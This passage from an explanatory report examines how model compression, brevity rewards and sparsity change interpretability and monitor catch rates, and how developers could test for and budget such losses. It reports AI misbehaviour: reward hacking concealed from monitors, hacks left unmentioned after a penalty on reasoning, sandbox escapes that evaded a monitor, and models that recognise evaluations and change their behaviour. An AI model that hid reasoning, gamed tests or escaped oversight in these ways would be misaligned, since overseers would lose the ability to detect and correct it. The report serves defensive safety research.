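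Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model to write reasoning that made its own output more predictable. For each question, they sampled several pairs of reasoning and output. A piece of reasoning earned more reward if it made its paired output more likely than the other pieces did on average. The training recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. On competition math, it recovered only 24 percent and kept about 73 percent of the savings. The improvements on science questions were similar in size when two other language models scored the reasoning.

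In this experiment, rewarding the model for writing more tokens worked about as well, but it did not work for a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and conceal it. A monitor caught 1.4 percent of that model's cheating at first, and 37.4 percent after the model was trained on the more informative reward. Training it on a reward for length raised the rate to only 3.9 percent, although the reasoning was almost the same length. Extra length seems to help when brevity has removed useful steps, but much less when the model has learned to hide something. So although Guan and colleagues found a link between longer reasoning and better monitoring, training a model to reason at greater length may not always make it easier to monitor.

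Compression also increased controllability, one of the two proxies that OpenAI tracks. When Anwar and colleagues told the models to follow constraints on how they wrote their reasoning, the original complied 3.2 percent of the time and the compressed model 9.1 percent. Shorter reasoning has fewer chances to break a rule, but the compressed model's rate was still 6.1 percent after a correction for length. This fits OpenAI's finding that models control their reasoning less well when asked to reason for longer. A model that can control its reasoning more easily could also more easily hide evidence from a monitor, although 9 percent is still a low rate. Neither version of the recovery training reversed the increase, and their length-corrected rates were 6.0 and 7.0 percent.

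## Sparse routing and sparse weights: a contrary case, and its price

Efficiency measures don't always make a model harder to interpret. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models save computation by using only a few experts per token, and this sparse routing may also make the neurons inside the experts easier to interpret. To make models more interpretable, some researchers train them with nearly every weight set to zero. This gives much simpler circuits but takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

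### Neurons in experts and in dense models

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how close neurons in MoE models come to this. They compared 12 models, some MoE and some dense, on 58 concepts from grammar, code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a typesetting language. They mostly matched the models by the number of parameters that process each token.

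For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, balanced between examples with the concept and examples without it. They gave each neuron j the score

aⱼ = |E[hⱼ | concept] − E[hⱼ | no concept]|

where hⱼ is the neuron's activation. They then trained a probe on only the k neurons with the highest scores, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If a concept has its own neuron, a probe should work well with k = 1. If the model spreads the concept over many neurons, the probe should do badly at first and improve as k rises.

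The probes were scored by F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged tokens that have the concept and R is the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags. In MoE models, a probe using one neuron often came close to the best score. Dense models usually needed more neurons, and the gap was widest when probes used only one (k = 1). The results are in charts, so the gap is hard to state as a single number, but it appeared in all four categories.

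OLMoE's neurons were cleaner than those of the dense model OLMo-7B. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, though OLMoE uses only 1 billion per token. This helps rule out size as the explanation, but the models also differ in depth and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

Neurons were easier to interpret in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, did better than dense models but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. Developers have been moving toward using more experts and activating a smaller share of them, because such models perform better for the compute they use. If sparser routing causes the difference, this trend is making neurons easier to interpret as a side effect.

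### Advantages the test gave to experts

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best score from any layer and, in MoE models, from any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 candidates, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers and so 32 candidates. The best of 1,024 candidates will tend to beat the best of 32 even if neurons in the two models are equally mixed. The same problem affects the trend with sparser routing, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 candidates and Mixtral only 256.

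The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. The router had therefore already done some of the sorting. This filter could also upset the balance of the samples. If a share p of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that flags every token has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.95 when p is 0.9. The researchers balanced the samples before filtering them. Unless they rebalanced them afterward, some high scores may reflect the router's choices more than the neurons' selectivity.

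An overseer could still use such a neuron, since the routing record shows when its expert was active. But a fair comparison would require scoring neurons on all tokens, counting an unused expert's neurons as zero, and searching equal numbers of candidates in both kinds of model.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe what entire experts do. They labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. An expert that the router selects may still contribute almost nothing, so they measured its contribution to a token x as

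gᵢ(x) × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where gᵢ(x) is the router's weight for expert i and Eᵢ(x) is the expert's output. A language model read the 20 passages in which this contribution peaked highest, along with the tokens the expert promoted there, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model then used the label to sort new passages, 10 in which the expert had been active and 10 in which other experts had been.

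Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and many of Qwen3's exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX expressions, and another promotes patent vocabulary. A Qwen3 expert responds to Iran's administrative geography.

This seems to conflict with *RouterInterp*, where the features that best predicted an expert's selection fell into about 11 groups of meanings. But Herbst and colleagues wrote their labels from the passages where an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what led the router to choose it. An expert could contribute strongly to one recognizable job and weakly to many unrelated ones. The label would then describe its main job well, but an auditor who treated it as complete would miss the others.

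To test the labels further, the researchers took 30 OLMoE experts and generated 20 sentences for each from its label alone. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should become active at the last "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert contributed the most to the expected word of any expert in its layer, or was at least in the top eight. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router left the expert unselected in 80 percent of cases.

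Those figures are less impressive than they look. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so an expert picked at random would go unselected 87.5 percent of the time. Ranking among the top eight also shows little more than that the expert was selected. The useful evidence is that the router consistently selected the experts on sentences written for them. The test estimates each expert's direct contribution to the word, but it does not switch the expert off to see whether the answer changes.

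### Why routing might reduce superposition

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) offer a possible mechanism in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They extended the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to several experts. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. The dense network kept all 20 dimensions together, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts, so the total number of parameters was the same apart from the router.

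They measured superposition by features per dimension. For a dense network with weight matrix W and m dimensions, they divided the sum of W's squared entries by m. The sum approximates the number of features, because each fully represented feature adds about 1 to it. For an MoE network, they averaged the same quantity over the experts, weighted by how often each was used. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell toward 1 as the number of experts rose.

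A plausible reason is that the router changes how often features are active within each expert. The networks that Elhage and colleagues studied packed rare features together. But a feature that is rare overall may be common among the inputs sent to one expert, and packing it with others there would cause more errors.

Packing is useful, however. In this experiment, the dense network had more superposition and reconstructed the features better. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap was smaller for networks with more experts.

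The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than Chaudhari and colleagues draw. They credit the ratio of active to total experts, but in this comparison that ratio stayed between one fifth and one quarter while the number and size of the experts changed. They also use "monosemantic" to mean that features interfere little with each other, which doesn't require each feature to have its own neuron. If two neurons store two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. The networks processed random numbers, so the experiment can suggest why routing helps but not how much it helps in a language model.

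### Training a model with few connections

An MoE model leaves most of its weights unused on any given token, but almost none of them are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until as few as 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

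A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. To see whether this produced simpler circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it with the activity of all other components frozen at its average, and counted the connections in that set.

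At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Deleting only the circuit for a task severely harmed performance on that task, so the model depended on that circuit.

The circuit for closing quotes is simple enough for a person to check in full, with only 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quote has opened, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then copies the quote type to the end of the string.

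Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, because it tests whether the explanation holds outside the examples used to find it.

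### Why pruning doesn't give the same result

OpenAI's method and magnitude pruning both remove the smallest weights, but magnitude pruning badly damaged SAE readings in Gemma. The difference is that OpenAI's models kept training after each removal and could rearrange their features.

Suppose a trained model has one neuron that computes A + B and another that computes A − B, where A and B are concepts. A later neuron can recover A by adding half of each neuron's output. If a developer prunes one of those two connections, the later neuron receives a mixture of A and B.

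A model trained under a limit on its number of nonzero weights can give concepts A and B a neuron each. If two neurons each hold a mixture of A and B instead, computing the mixtures takes four weights and recovering the concepts takes another four. Separate neurons need only two weights in and two out. Both arrangements produce the same outputs, but the readable one uses half as many weights, so the limit favors it.

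The degree of sparsity also differs. Most of the pruning experiments removed 60 percent of the weights or less. After losing 60 percent, a neuron with 2,000 inputs would still have 800, far too many for a person to trace. If only 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero, it would have 2.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros usually prevent a program from using them. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program could in principle skip every multiplication by zero, but it would usually have to run on the slower circuits.

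During training, the program also has to compute updates for every weight, even those set to zero, because a zero weight might grow large enough to replace one of the kept weights. Better software could reduce the computation required, but the researchers think models with this kind of sparsity are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

The approach also hasn't scaled far. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this limit. DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly a thousand times that many parameters on each token.

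OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to deal with the extra compute that sparse models need: training them more efficiently, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker on a second task. If this worked at scale, a developer could deploy the more efficient dense model and study its sparse partner, but both tests used a model with only four layers.

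### Whether the circuits describe the model

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, though on one of three tasks only some of the sparse models had them.

Drori then ran the search procedure on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence that began with a male name and "when" after one that began with a female name. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10. A search that can find a circuit for a nonsense task may also assemble one for a real task from parts that the model uses differently.

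In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently used a shortcut, such as choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, that the full model did not rely on.

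Drori blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The tests also set deleted components to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. Still, the 16-fold figure comes from much the same procedure, so it may not accurately measure how much simpler the models are.

Better support comes from a test that doesn't search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to no more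 than half of the text and hold up reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and data | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the best comparison, since those models differ mainly in sparsity. The sixfold difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more readable. But about nine in ten nonzero weights in the sparse model still had no reliable short explanation.

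### Sparse activity and clean features

In the undated post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes three properties. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to each other. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, which guarantees few connections if one treats the model's own neurons and channels as its features.

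Sparse activity alone doesn't make a neuron readable. A neuron might fire on only one token in a thousand, with half of those tokens in legal citations and half in chess moves. An overseer who saw it fire would not know which it had detected. Rare activity can even encourage unrelated features to share a neuron, as it did in the toy models of superposition.

Clean features don't guarantee readable connections either. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, even perfectly identified features would pass information through a limited number of dimensions. Large weights could therefore appear to connect features that never interact in real text.

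Strictly limiting how many neurons fire can make them easier to interpret if the layer is also wide enough for neurons to specialize. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons fire in each layer. A language model described each neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on other passages. Its predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. The figure for a dense model of the same width was only 66.7 percent, so width alone doesn't explain the gain.

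The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach the same loss. It also has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the top 8, so having few active neurons doesn't necessarily mean little computation. An MoE router, by contrast, selects experts before running them.

The researchers also compressed clean neurons from the same model by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the original ones. One of these dense neurons responded to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time, among other things. This is direct evidence that distilling a wide layer into a narrower one can make the neurons harder to interpret, though only for one layer of a very small model.

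Standard tools may also fail to reveal clean neurons. An SAE trained on the sparse layer's output should have recovered the vectors that the layer's neurons write, but the average cosine similarity to the closest match was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. In *Training for Interpretability*, a small single-author experiment, a similar limit on activity made neurons about 30 percent less mixed but worsened SAE reconstruction.

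A larger design gave mixed results with a more moderate increase in training compute. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in which the input to every MLP passes through a small set of active features. Compared with SAEs fitted to dense models, these features showed less absorption, and changing the model's answer took fewer edits. But language models described the features less accurately, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of SAE. The researchers estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model of similar ability.

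### Which kinds of sparsity help

| Kind of sparsity | Largest scale tested | Price at similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Few active experts | Tens of billions of parameters | Usually a saving |
| Few active features before each MLP | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the training computation |
| Few active neurons in a wide layer | Five layers, children's stories | Eight times as many neurons per layer |
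| Few nonzero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

Sparse routing is the only one of these methods that developers already use to save money. The evidence for it also comes from the largest models, but those models differ in other ways, and the test favored experts. The case for sparse weights and strictly limited activity is stronger because researchers trained matched models, though only very small ones.

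The dense baseline may also be easier to read than these comparisons suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with SAE features. A developer who already uses an MoE model may therefore get neurons that are somewhat easier to interpret without doing anything extra, but would need to test that model to know. For now, models with sparse weights are useful mainly for research, because they are far too expensive to replace the models that people use.

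## How a developer could detect the loss

The same efficiency objective can affect two models in opposite ways, so a developer has to measure its effect on the model in question. Published studies have each done part of this. Duan ran an old sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a rounded model, Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on pruned models, Makarov tested old steering directions on quantized models, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured what a monitor could detect in shortened reasoning. A full check would combine these steps in roughly the order below.

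### Recording a baseline

The developer first collects a fixed set of inputs that nobody used to fit the tools. Some are positive cases, on which the monitor should raise an alarm, and the rest are harmless. The developer runs the original model on all of them and stores the text, the tool's score and the monitor's decision for each one. These individual records are necessary because two models can both average 95 percent and miss entirely different cases.

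A developer can also reduce false alarms by listing the important concepts in advance and testing only the features that overseers use for them. If a developer tests 1,000 SAE features for a change at the 5 percent significance level, about 50 will appear to have changed even if none has. Features on the list with weak peak activity need the closest attention, because such features failed most often when Duan rounded Gemma's weights.

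For length rewards and balancing losses, the baseline has to be a second training run on the same data without the reward or loss. A pair of smaller runs would use less compute, but the result might not hold for the full-sized model.

### Running the old tool on both models

Next, the developer runs the unaltered tool on both models with identical inputs. For a probe or an SAE, both models should process exactly the same text, including an answer written beforehand, because differences in wording between their own answers could look like damage to the tool, as in Khatri's experiment. A chain-of-thought monitor reads what the model writes, so the developer can keep only the prompt the same and should sample several responses from each model.

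A developer should also run the original model through the whole procedure twice, as a control. Every feature matched perfectly in Duan's control, but two runs of a live service will match less closely, because servers process requests in changing groups, which can alter the rounding, and random sampling produces different words. If 2 percent of a monitor's decisions change between two runs of the original model and 3 percent change between the original and compressed models, compression accounts for only about one percentage point. Duan also repeated one comparison with different amounts of text and on random subsets, which is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the sample.

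A distilled student may have fewer or narrower layers than its teacher, so the teacher's probe may not run on it. In that case, the developer has to start with the next step.

### Refitting the tool

If the old tool does worse on the compressed model, the developer fits a new one to find out whether the cause is tool mismatch or a loss of legibility. The new tool should go on both models, with the same amount of data and the same settings. Here is an invented example, in which every probe has the same false-alarm rate:

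| Harmful prompts caught | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 95% | 80% |
| New probe | 94% | 92% |

The old probe scored 15 points lower on the compressed model than on the original. Refitting the probe to the compressed model recovered 12 of those points, which were due to tool mismatch. A new probe fitted to the original model scored 2 points higher than the one fitted to the compressed model, and this difference is the best estimate of the loss of legibility. The remaining point is the gap between the old and new probes on the original model, so it comes from the refitting, perhaps because the new probe had less training data. A developer who fitted a new probe only to the compressed model would have estimated the loss of legibility at 3 points.

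The new tool should also be as simple as the old one. If a weighted sum of activations used to detect harmful intent and now only a large neural network can, the information is still in the model but has become harder to read. A large network might even infer the intent itself from what the activations preserve of the prompt, and its success would then show little about how the model represents harm.

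SAEs take more work, because the developer has to train them with several seeds on the original model to see how much variation is normal, and someone has to label the new features. Gupte and colleagues mention crosscoders as another option. But each comparison between the original and a compressed version requires its own crosscoder, so a developer who releases one model in five compressed forms would have to train five.

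Refitting a monitor that reads written reasoning means giving it new instructions or more training. This can help if the model now expresses the same things differently, but not if it no longer mentions them.

### Testing interventions

Gupte and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can fail after compression: it may reconstruct activations badly, its features may fire on the wrong inputs, or changing a feature may no longer have the expected effect. They point out that the average reconstruction score can be 0.99 even when 5 percent of the features behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate. In the Gemma SAE with 16,384 features, that would be about 820 features.

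The concept-removal and selectivity tests from SAEBench use only stored activations. To learn whether a feature still influences the output, the developer has to change it while the model generates text. If an SAE has a feature for flattery, for example, the developer can insert the SAE's full reconstruction into the model and count flattering answers, then repeat the run with that feature set to zero. A third run, with an unrelated feature of similar strength set to zero instead, shows how much the count changes when any such feature is removed.

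If removing the feature cuts flattering answers by 40 percent in the original model but by only 10 percent in the compressed one, the feature has lost most of its influence, even if it still activates on the same text. Other components may have taken over its role, as they did when Gupta and colleagues damaged attention heads in Pythia-410M. An overseer could still use the feature to detect flattery but should no longer expect to control flattery with it.

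A developer can test written reasoning by deleting or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer changes less often after training for brevity, the model probably depends less on what it writes.

### Measuring the catch rate of the monitor in use

An overseer relies on a complete monitor, which may combine a probe, a language model and an alarm threshold. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that an observer mainly needs to identify particular aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, and for most practical purposes does not need to establish that the model's reasoning is faithful. The most useful single number is therefore the catch rate, the share of positive cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. The g-mean² score used for shortened reasoning refines this measure for cases where nobody can tell which answers a cue caused.

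The developer should measure the catch rate on the model as served, with the same numerical precision, software, system prompt and length limits that users get. The monitor may have changed too, since developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. If the developer quantizes both the model and its monitor, it should test each change separately to find out which one lowered the catch rate.

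Finding positive cases is harder, because a model that hasn't been released has no record of real misuse. Developers mostly use invented transcripts of an AI agent causing harm, and the way they produce these can affect the results more than the compression does. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. A developer comparing two models should use several methods, and the same ones for both. If the monitor reads chains of thought, each model also has to produce its own cases, because transcripts the compressed model didn't write can't show whether compression has made its reasoning less informative.

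The developer also has to decide whether to measure undetected escapes as a share of attempts or of all runs. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from AISI's test of whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what they can do) without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

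For a compressed model, both the refusal rate and the detection rate matter. Kadadekar found that some quantized models refuse far fewer requests than their originals. If refusals fell from 64 to 40 percent and nothing else changed, undetected escapes would rise from 16 to 27 percent of runs. A developer who looked only at the attempts the model carried out would see no difference, because the same share of them would go undetected.

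### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a monitor caught 95 percent of positive cases on the original model, and the developer wants to know if the rate has fallen to 92 percent on the compressed one. That fall would raise the number of misses from 5 to 8 per 100 positive cases, a 60 percent increase.

With separate samples of n positive cases for each model, the standard error of the difference between the two catch rates is

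SE = √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / n) = √(0.1211 / n)

A test at the usual 5 percent level reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that mark (80 percent power), the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So 0.03 must equal 2.80 × SE, which gives

n = 2.80² × 0.1211 / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The developer therefore needs about 1,055 positive cases per model. With 200 per model, the test would detect the fall only about 23 percent of the time, and the developer might easily mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence that nothing had changed.

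Running the same cases through both models usually reduces the number. Let b be the share of cases that the monitor catches only on the original model and c the share it catches only on the compressed one. The fall in the catch rate is b − c, and the number of cases is

n = 2.80² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

If b is 4 percent and c is 1 percent, n is about 430. Cases with the same result on both models don't count toward b or c, so they add no noise. The saving depends on the monitor missing mostly the same cases on both models. If its misses on the two models were unrelated, b would be 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 and c would be 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046, and the formula would again give 1,055. Even then, the developer could use one set of cases for both models.

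These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but invented attacks often aren't. A developer might write 100 scenarios and generate 10 variants of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 cases contain only as much information as about 357 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), so adding scenarios helps more than adding variants.

Reporting a confidence interval is also more informative than saying only that the test found nothing. If 430 paired cases show no net change, but the results differ on 5 percent of them, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 2.1 percentage points to a rise of the same size. The developer can then say that a larger fall is unlikely.

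### Alarm thresholds that no longer fit

Compression can shift or stretch a probe's scores. If the alarm threshold stays fixed, this changes both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, even if the probe separates harmful from harmless inputs as well as before.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless inputs and at 3.97 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then catches 95 percent of harmful inputs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. The last column below shows the catch rate after the developer moves the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1 percent.

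| Effect of compression | Catch rate | False alarms | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1% | 95% |
| All scores shrink by a tenth | 92% | 0.5% | 95% |
| All scores rise by 0.3 | 97% | 2.1% | 95% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 0.24 | 92% | 1% | 92% |

The second and fourth rows have the same catch rate at the old threshold. A new threshold completely fixes the problem in the second row, but in the fourth the probe has become worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. In the third row, the probe catches more harmful inputs but also raises more false alarms, which a developer who tests only harmful inputs would miss. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to about 21,000 a day, and the staff who review them might start to ignore them.

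The developer therefore also needs many harmless inputs. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 9,500 of them. They are much easier to get than positive cases because most traffic is harmless. The developer should set the new threshold on one sample and measure the results on another, since a threshold will look more accurate than it is on the sample used to set it.

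### A measure that improved while oversight got worse

A single measure can mislead badly, as in a case that Google described in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on that model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

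A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its hacks at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end.

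A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). The reasoning was still useful to a monitor because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks even at the end.

The penalty was meant to stop cheating rather than save computation, but a length reward could also make a model look better behaved than it is, because shorter reasoning contains fewer suspicious words even if the model's behavior hasn't improved. Google could see the problem because it also checked the solutions for hacking. A developer testing a compressed model also needs a way to identify bad behavior that doesn't depend on the monitor being tested. For coding tasks, this could be a hidden set of tests that a cheating solution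 would fail.

The analysis also included a baseline, which is needed to test the effect of a training objective. In a comparable run with no visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty a much more likely cause of the decline than training in general.

### Probes in production

Google and OpenAI already use activation probes in their monitoring. Companies also publish some tests of complete monitors. AISI cites safety documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that report results on invented attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) evaluates the automated monitors that review internal use of its models after the fact.

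Outsiders can't learn from such results whether a company retests its probes each time it quantizes a model or distills a smaller one, and it is unclear how often companies do. Companies have good reason to retest, because compression changes the activations, and Kramár and colleagues found that longer prompts alone were enough to break some of the Gemini probes. A company could settle the question by publishing, for every version it serves, the date of the last test, the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and whether it had refitted the probe.

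Outside evaluators could check such figures without the company having to publish them. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring. Their organization, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. One claim to test is that monitors cover every setting where the company uses its models internally. A compressed version that staff use every day, but on which nobody has tested the monitor, would be an obvious gap in that coverage.

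The original model's baseline will also go out of date. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected. If a company replaces its model and compresses the new one at the same time, a comparison with last year's figures would mix the effects of the two changes.

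### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. A monitor's catch rate in tests of such a model may not predict its catch rate in ordinary use.

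A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 acts on it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the same paper, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

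If two versions of a model suspect a test equally often and react in the same way, comparing them largely cancels out the distortion. But an efficiency objective could upset this balance. A model trained for brevity might stop writing that it suspects a test even when it still does. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a version of Mythos that recognized tests and adjusted its behavior with no trace in its reasoning, so fewer written suspicions would be weak evidence of less awareness. A probe for test awareness could help, but compression might have damaged that probe too, so it needs the same baseline and refitting as any other.

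The developer can also run each case in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one that imitates real traffic as closely as possible. If the compressed model's catch rate falls only in the realistic form, the ordinary test has missed a loss. This method works only if the model takes the realistic form for real traffic, and a model that considers the possibility of a test in 96 percent of runs leaves very few runs to compare.

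## How a developer could budget for the loss

Once a developer has measured how much oversight a cheaper model loses, someone has to decide whether the saving is worth it. Making that decision well is easier before anyone knows how much money a strict one would cost. An interpretability budget would be a limit the developer sets, before changing the model, on how far a named oversight measure may fall.

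The limit should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether a model meets it. For example, it could require the monitor to catch at least 93 percent of the harmful actions in a particular test set while raising false alarms on no more than 1 percent of the harmless ones. The budget needs an owner who can stop a release, preferably someone who isn't responsible for serving costs. The budget should also specify what happens if the model falls short, such as refitting the monitor or keeping the original model in service. A written record of the results and any exceptions would let a reviewer check later whether the developer followed the rule.

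A developer has to measure each change against the same baseline. If the developer instead allows a fall of 2 points from the previous version, five changes could lower a catch rate from 95 to 85 percent without any of them exceeding the limit.

Companies already use tests that can stop a model for reasons other than lost interpretability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before wider internal use, and reports that OpenAI paused workloads that did not comply with its new safeguards. A budget would set a similar rule for how well developers can still oversee a model after an efficiency change.

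The budget should cover changes that seem unrelated to oversight. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that one set of weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that improving one can affect others in ways nobody anticipated. This is also a reason to include only a few measures in the budget.

### A floor or a price

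A developer could treat the limit as a fixed minimum and reject any version below it, however much that version saves. Or it could assign a value to the lost oversight, subtract that from the saving and choose the version with the largest remainder.

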